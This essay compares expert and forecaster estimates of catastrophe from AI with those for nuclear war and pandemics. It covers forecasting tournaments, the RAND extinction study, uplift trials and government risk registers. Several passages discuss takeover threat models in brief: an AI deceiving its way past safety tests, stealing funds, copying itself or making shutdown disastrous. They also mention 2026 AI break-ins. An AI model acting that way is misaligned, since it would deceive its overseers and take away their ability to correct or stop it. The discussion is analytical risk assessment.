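*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

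Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%), so the models did not significantly help people finish. But the group with models made more partial progress. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, and it did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

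Few people finished in either group, so even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. It is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A real attempt would also be harder, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But models have improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

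The models scored high on written biology tests but had done little to help beginners in the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would expect a gap like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change its surroundings). Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, so people owe their power mainly to tools and institutions. By the same reasoning, a more capable AI becomes more powerful only to the extent that it gains control over things in the world, and people can refuse it that control.

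Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and reorganising work around those products are separate stages, and the last can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Hospitals and courts have even more reason to be cautious, because their mistakes can ruin lives. They think this delay also protects people from misaligned systems, because an AI that took its instructions far too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

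Critics doubt the delay will be that long. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals have started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to set a policy. A more serious problem is that AI companies adopt AI fastest. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Loss of control could begin inside such a company while slower adopters, such as hospitals, were still running pilot schemes.

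Screening AI on small jobs would catch clumsy systems, but not one that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction. An AI may also gain power without anyone's permission. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 article by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. No AI has done that on any scale, but the agents that entered Hugging Face did so without the company having adopted them.

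Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote an article with members of the AI Futures Project in which both sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and went into use in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is therefore more convincing for today's AI than for a superintelligence, which could do much of the work of adoption itself.

### Could people stop it in time?

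Some critics argue that AI threatens human survival only when people are careless, gullible or malicious, so the sensible response is to address those failings. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. It fits the break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic disclosed well, because they happened after someone had set up the tests wrongly, and better procedures would have prevented them.

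The argument is much weaker as a reason to ignore scenarios in which an AI takes over. If every accident with a machine counts as a human failing, blaming human failings is true but doesn't tell anyone what to fix. Finding out which failings matter most requires studying how a takeover could happen. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, and note that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence. Leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun flatly disagree about the risk, so at least one side must be badly wrong.

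A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that even a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and so would have reason to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. He has since warned that AI could be an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

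Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on these chances once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, influence public opinion and break into military networks. It could spread copies of itself, or work its way so deeply into power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster.

People who argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous in itself move rather quickly from "much better than people" to "able to defeat any precaution". Sotos makes the useful objection that if a plan requires billions of doses of a modified virus, or transmitters all over the world, somebody has to manufacture them. Intelligence can't make them appear overnight, so people would have some time to interfere. Intelligence also isn't the only thing that makes something dangerous, since snakes have tiny brains and still kill about 100,000 people a year.

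Dependence on people offers less protection than Richards and colleagues suggest. A superintelligence that needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them working, but it wouldn't have to obey them, just as a farmer depends on his cattle without taking orders from them.

Several chances to intervene are reassuring only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are four, each with a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they are independent, all four fail less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). If they succeed or fail together, all four fail 30% of the time. An AI skilled at deception might use that skill to pass its safety tests, win access to important systems and persuade its operators to leave it running. The chance that all four fail is therefore somewhere between these two figures, possibly nearer to 30%.

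The most promising time to intervene is before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. At least one company has since shown that it can stop, as Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But that was a short pause by one company after visible damage, and stopping before a superintelligence exists would mean acting on a warning sign.

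### Could it kill everyone?

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes a study he led at RAND, a research organisation, on how an AI could cause human extinction. His team began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

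They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't contaminate all usable farmland. A vast number of people would die, but some would survive and could rebuild.

The team did consider engineered pandemics a plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes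 could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases made without international monitors stopping it.

So the study did not rule out two of its three routes to extinction, although both would be extremely difficult. Vermeer writes that an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises these conditions as if someone would have to program the AI to cause devastation and give it the access and authority to do so. But Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

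The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND had no reason to limit a superintelligence to three methods, since a mind much better than ours might think of others. That is possible but untestable, and one could say the same of any imagined enemy. The group's better objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI that gained control in a similar way would have as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors.

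The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb the next city. An AI would need an equally convincing threat and a way to enforce its orders afterwards. But taking control clearly requires much less than killing everyone, down to the last isolated village. Even if a superintelligence could never kill everyone at once, it could still cause an existential catastrophe in the broader sense by leaving humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. RAND deliberately excluded that outcome from its study, so we can infer little about how hard it would be to cause from the difficulty of extinction.

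## How likely is catastrophe from AI compared with other causes?

Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare with estimates for nuclear war or pandemics. Some include AI takeovers that leave people alive, while others count only deaths. The estimates also cover different periods and come from different people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute avoided much of this problem by asking one large group about all three dangers, using the same dates and definitions.

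### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams, debated, and revised their numbers if persuaded. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons.

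The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions that ran past 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The idea is that people who understand a question should also know where informed opinion will settle. But participants can also score well just by knowing their colleagues. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

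A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start died within five years, which today would be over 800 million deaths. Neither the 1918 influenza pandemic nor the Second World War would qualify. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. An AI takeover that killed few people would count as neither.

The table gives the median chances by 2100. The figures for AI come from Hadshar, those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

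| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Different experts supplied the different rows in the expert columns: about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and only seven experts on biological threats. The columns therefore don't show that any expert ranked the dangers in that order. The superforecasters answered for every row, though fewer of them took the separate survey on pathogens. The institute kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament because open discussion might have given attackers ideas.

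### A tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast for each risk shows roughly how they differ. Superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction about 18% of the time, against 2% for a nuclear one. Participants pointed out that a war between great powers would hit the Northern Hemisphere hardest and that nobody would aim a warhead at a remote Pacific island. A hostile AI could also keep looking for survivors, whereas a war stops when the weapons run out.

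Superforecasters rated natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity, but engineered pathogens about five times more likely to kill nearly everyone.

A lower threshold also includes disasters that have happened within living memory. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, estimated a 23% chance that war will kill over a million people in a single year within the next decade, and a 22% chance that natural pandemics will.

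The order also depends on the date. These are the tournament's medians for AI and nuclear weapons over shorter periods:

| Outcome and group | AI by 2030 | Nuclear by 2030 | AI by 2050 | Nuclear by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 1% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
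| Extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 0.12% |

AI ranks first in none of the four rows for 2030, but in three of them for 2050. Nuclear weapons already exist, so their risk accumulates at a fairly steady rate, and the superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2100 both work out to 0.05% or 0.06% a year. Their figure for an AI catastrophe grows more than 200-fold between those dates because they expected nearly all of the danger to come from systems nobody had built yet.

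These numbers reflect opinion in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who now expects powerful AI much sooner than people did then has reason to move some of the later risk into this decade, which would raise the risk in the 2030 column.

### Do the missed AI forecasts discredit the superforecasters?

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters also did worse than the experts at predicting results on three AI benchmarks. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

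Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much this should count. Suppose a person began by trusting the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress. After the olympiad result, the weight on the experts should be

8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) ≈ 0.79.

The three benchmarks point in the same direction, but they add less evidence than they seem to because the same surge in language model progress produced all four results. The experts also forecast poorly, since they too thought the gold medal very unlikely.

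Forecasters can be wrong about the speed of AI progress without being wrong about its danger. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and how worried they were about the long run. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those questions overall. Both groups greatly overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't skeptical of new technology in general. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better, on average, than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

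A survey after the tournament helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, first using their own views of when AGI would arrive and then assuming it had arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The assumption raised the median estimate from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. (The 0.225% differs from the figure in the table because only a subset of participants answered.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, and still six times as high with it.

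A superforecaster who has become nearly certain of AGI by 2070 should probably raise an estimate of a few tenths of a percent to about 1%. The olympiad provides very little evidence about the remaining sixfold difference, which concerns what AGI would do once it existed.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and arguing with 11 experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100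 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of those in the worried group who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had started to take notice after GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. Disbelief in powerful AI doesn't explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

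Many of the sceptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century but saw a substantial risk over the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were also asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including mass death short of extinction and lives of misery. The worried group put the probability of these at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

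The two groups' dates reflected different ways of thinking. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group reasoned from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither group could prove the other's wrong.

The sceptics did say that demonstrations would change their views. The best test the two groups found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. To illustrate a useful test, they describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming result. She raises her estimate to 3.37% if the result occurs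 and lowers it to 0.41% if it doesn't. The break-ins of summer 2026 did not go as far as the METR test requires.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for participants' failure to converge. Participants may have been looking for confirmation of their views rather than weighing the evidence impartially, with no fear of being proved wrong in their lifetimes. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

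The experts may also have been an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were the most open to strange ideas. If so, this would have raised their median by an unknown amount.

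Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### What stands behind each number

The estimates for natural pandemics have the best data. Several tournament teams looked up how often in history a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and most commonly arrived at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At a constant yearly rate r, the chance of at least one such event in t years is

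1 − (1 − r)ᵗ,

which for the 78 years to 2100 gives 21% to 24%. Yet the superforecasters settled on 3.63% and the experts on 8.14%, mostly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance to keep outbreaks smaller than in the past. They may well be right, but even the danger with the longest record ended up with a figure that judgement had cut by a factor of six.

Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years without causing a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. Some participants used the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk from that record. If something hasn't happened in n years, a yearly chance much above 3/n is hard to believe, because n years without it would then have had less than a 5% probability. Here the limit is 3/77, or 3.9% a year. But that rate would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 95% likely, so the 77-year record alone rules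 out very little.

Participants used their judgement to get from there to 4%. They disagreed about how close the Cuban missile crisis and various false alarms had come to war, and about how many other close calls remain secret. They disagreed even more about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a world war would. One team found that the answer changed by a factor of ten or more depending on how they counted past events. A later study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, found that superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 1% and experts put it at 5%, so experts are more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons too.

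There is even less historical precedent for engineered pathogens. Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War, but no biological attack is known or suspected to have killed 100,000 people. Many participants doubted that an army would want a weapon it can't aim. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, and that a group hoping to kill everybody would not care about aim. Williams points out that the experts rated the overall danger far higher than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to it, such as laboratory leaks. She suggests that some participants may not have connected the overall danger with the particular routes, or that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

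That last possibility complicates the comparison. If an AI designs a virus and a government releases it in a war, somebody has to decide which danger to blame. Samotsvety count such an event under every heading that applies. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its current panel about the death of more than 10% of humanity from any source, and then about a catastrophe of that size "directly caused by AI". The choice of a word like "directly" could change which danger ranks highest.

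### Choosing something to compare AI with

No AI has come close to killing a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class, a set of past events that the arrival of a superhuman AI might resemble. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several, and its figures for a 50-year period vary greatly depending on which class is used.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
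|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Nearly 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% |

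The average for the first class is more than 1,200 times the average for the last. The result also depends on the type of average used. Freitas-Groff's 6.69% is an arithmetic mean, which a few very high rates can raise. The geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, is less affected by those rates and is 0.524% for the same class.

The figure for inventions looks more solid than it is. Humanity has survived every invention so far, so a plain count gives a rate of zero. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard assumption about unknown rates, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After n inventions and no extinctions, it puts the chance for the next one at

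0.5 / (n + 1).

A person who counts ten threatening inventions in history gets 4.5%, and one who counts a hundred gets 0.5%. Nobody has an agreed list.

None of the classes fits well. The comparison with other species is too pessimistic because mammoths, unlike us, couldn't study the hunters before they arrived or decide whether to let them in. The comparison with other proposed causes of extinction is probably too optimistic, because an AI might plan and an asteroid can't. Critics call the method "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff accepts the complaint up to a point but thinks the exercise still shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. For example, people who give weight to the fate of other species will worry much more than people who group AI with supernovas.

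Combining the classes in different ways, he gets a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Both groups' tournament medians for 2100 fall within the range of these averages. His averages for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would end up controlling are much higher, at 16% to 26%. This fits the earlier point about conquest and suggests that extinction forecasts leave out a large part of what people fear.

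### Toby Ord and his critics

The best-known ranking is from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, such as an AI ruling over humanity forever.

Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His wider definition and longer period explain some of that gap, but they can't explain why he and the superforecasters ranked the other two dangers in opposite order. Ord thought engineered pandemics were over 30 times as threatening as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. In a 2024 talk looking back at the book, Ord said that the danger from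 climate change had fallen since he wrote it and that the danger from nuclear war had risen. His figure for nuclear war in the book would have to rise a hundredfold to equal his figure for AI.

James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book soon after it appeared, put the risk from AI at 0.0005% by 2120, according to Hadshar. That is 20,000 times lower than Ord's estimate and 20 times lower than the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range. Estimates this small usually come from multiplying several probabilities. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong, and each has about a 9% chance given the ones before it, the disaster's probability is about 0.0005%.

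The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also multiplied, and got a very different answer. He gave a 65% chance that by 2070 companies could afford to build AI that plans and understands its situation, 80% to strong incentives to do so, 40% to such systems being much harder to build safely than dangerously, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage:

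0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

Two further steps brought this down to 5%. He gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would grow until it disempowered all of humanity, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Splitting a forecast into steps shows where two people differ, but it doesn't supply evidence for any of the steps. One cause, such as a race between companies, might also bring about several steps at once.

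David Thorstad, another philosopher, criticizes the high estimates on different grounds. In a long series of posts on what he calls the exaggeration of existential risks, he argues that authors writing about climate change, pandemics and AI state alarming probabilities with little published argument to support them. This is a fair criticism of Ord, who presented his numbers as his own judgement after years of study, not as the output of a model. But the lack of evidence for Ord's 1 in 10 doesn't support Fodor's 1 in 200,000, which needs evidence just as much.

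### What AI researchers say

Estimates from surveys of AI researchers usually fall between Ord's and the superforecasters'. The largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had recently published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5%. The group's 2022 survey had the same median. These surveys didn't include matching questions about nuclear war or disease, so their results can't be used to rank AI against either.

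The 5% figure is uncertain, partly because survey response rates were low. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Researchers who build AI also have no special knowledge of how armies and governments would respond to a hostile AI.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, higher than for the broader question. The two estimates are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

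The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among the public. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of small probabilities. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less swayed, because they had settled views or more practice with probability. Even if they were a thousand times less sensitive to the wording than the public, it could still produce a difference as large as the one between 3% and 0.38%.

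## Why do official risk rankings place AI so differently?

Governments and international organisations also rank risks, and they place AI very differently. The UK government leaves it off its main chart of national emergencies. The World Economic Forum ranks it 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Researchers at RAND, working for the US government, included it among six dangers that could set back civilisation, but didn't rank the six by probability.

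Officials disagree about AI much less than these rankings suggest. The rankings differ mostly because they measure different things and their readers use them for different purposes.

### How the UK scores a national emergency

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, which came out in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. Its main readers are people who plan for emergencies in businesses, charities and local services.

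According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The impact score reflects its most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario will happen within five years, or within two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these threats change faster.

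| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact, but the government considers it unlikely. The impact score for a loss of drinking water rose to 5 this year, after officials found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

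The register wasn't meant to compare threats to human survival. It excludes highly unlikely extremes, which probably rules out a pathogen designed to kill everyone. The guide's one example of nuclear conflict is a miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies, and the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version. The register therefore can't be used to show that AI matters less than nuclear war.

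### Why AI is missing from the chart

AI is not on the chart because the chart shows only acute risks, and the government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. An acute risk is an event, such as a flood, that has a beginning and an end and needs an emergency response. A chronic risk gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years.

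The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 chronic risks without scoring them. The government says its usual scoring works less well for problems that last for years and affect many systems at once, so officials used workshops and future scenarios instead. The entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, cyberattacks, a possible arms race and the use of AI to design biological weapons. It also includes the possibility that AI will advance faster than safety measures, but doesn't mention loss of control.

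AI can still affect the chart indirectly. The officials in charge of each acute risk have to show how chronic risks make it worse. For example, if AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, that should appear in the cyberattack scores.

This arrangement suits the gradual effects of AI, such as lost jobs, better than it suits loss of control, which could begin on a particular day and require an immediate emergency response from the government. Officials already treat climate change as a chronic risk and a heatwave as an acute one, and they could divide AI risks in the same way.

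In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he didn't give their scores, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a House of Lords debate reported by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted warnings about loss of control from the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute. AI's absence from the chart is therefore poor evidence that British officials dismiss the danger.

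The UK government has a practical reason for leaving an AI escaping control off its public risk register. It prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, whatever the cause. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm or an AI has cut off its electricity. But the usual plans assume that the cause of an emergency will stop, or at least won't adapt to the response. An AI that had escaped control might attack the grid again as engineers repaired it. An emergency planner who reads only the public register won't learn that this assumption could fail.

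### What the chart would do with AI

Estimates of AI risk usually cover a decade or a century, so they need converting before anyone can put them on the chart. If the chance of a disaster over T years is p, and the risk is the same every year, the chance over t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(t/T).

A 10% chance over ten years then becomes 1 − 0.9^(5/10), or about 5.1%, over five. The table shows three other estimates converted the same way. The last two are the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, first by AI experts and then by superforecasters.

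| Estimate | Chance in five years | Score | Chance in two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in 10 years | 5.1% | 4 | 2.1% | 3 |
| 1% in 10 years | 0.50% | 2 | 0.20% | 2 |
| 3% in 78 years | 0.20% | 1 | 0.08% | 1 |
| 0.38% in 78 years | 0.02% | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |

Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% in the next decade would put AI in the same square as the pandemic, while a 1% chance over the decade would put it two rows lower. Converted to the chart's timescale, the experts' 3% falls just below the 0.2% boundary before rounding, so it shares the bottom row with the superforecasters' 0.38%. The chart therefore doesn't show the roughly eightfold difference that the two groups argued over for months in the tournament.

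The two-year columns matter because it isn't obvious whether a hostile AI counts as malicious. A terrorist who uses AI clearly does, but a system that learned the wrong aim in training might plan and deceive like an attacker even though nobody meant any harm. If officials classified it as malicious, the two-year period alone would lower Hubinger's estimate from a 4 to a 3.

It is also a mistake to assume that AI risk is spread evenly over the years. That assumption works for asteroids, because the next five years are about as dangerous as any other five, but most of the feared danger from AI comes from systems that don't exist yet. If the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly, the chance by 2030 would be about 0.2%, roughly twenty times their actual forecast for that date.

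The timing of the risk could change AI's place on the chart even if the ten-year estimate stayed the same. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% over the decade but expects only a fifth of it to fall in the first five years. The five-year chance used for the chart is then 2%, which scores 3. If only a twentieth falls in those years, the chance is 0.5%, which scores 2.

A low score today could be accurate and still be a poor reason to delay. Officials could raise the score as the danger came closer, but that might leave too little time if the danger grew quickly or preparations were slow. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace it would double 15 times in five years. Governments might also need more than five years to agree on limits and find ways to enforce them.

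The impact score has a different problem. It stops at 5, so human extinction would get the same score as a national power cut. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a power cut has a 0.5% chance in five years and would kill 5,000 people, for an expected loss of 25 lives. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.024% in five years. With a British population of 69 million, that is an expected loss of about 17,000 lives in the UK alone, over 600 times as many. Yet the power cut would sit one row higher because it is more likely.

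That figure depends on a guess at a tiny probability, so it doesn't prove that the government should spend 600 times as much on AI. The cap also makes sense for the register's readers, such as water companies, which can plan for weeks without electricity but not for human extinction.

Before scoring AI, officials would have to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. A sceptic would exclude an AI takeover as a highly unlikely extreme and write about a large cyberattack instead, while someone who shared Hubinger's view would insist on including the takeover. Officials would therefore face the main dispute about superintelligence before they placed AI on the chart.

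Officials could write several scenarios instead of choosing one. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the method behind the classified assessment, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. A set for AI might include a break-in at several hospitals, a system that its developers couldn't shut down for a week, and a permanent loss of control. These would probably get quite different scores, which would be more informative than one score for "AI".

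### What the World Economic Forum measures

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* came out in January, before the summer's break-ins. The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts, including people from business, government and universities. They rated the severity of each of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by average rating.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
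|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

AI rises 25 places when the period is longer, but almost any risk that people expect to worsen slowly also rises. Biodiversity loss, for example, rises 24 places. The Forum suggests that respondents see the harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of other risks that are already pressing, such as war and disinformation.

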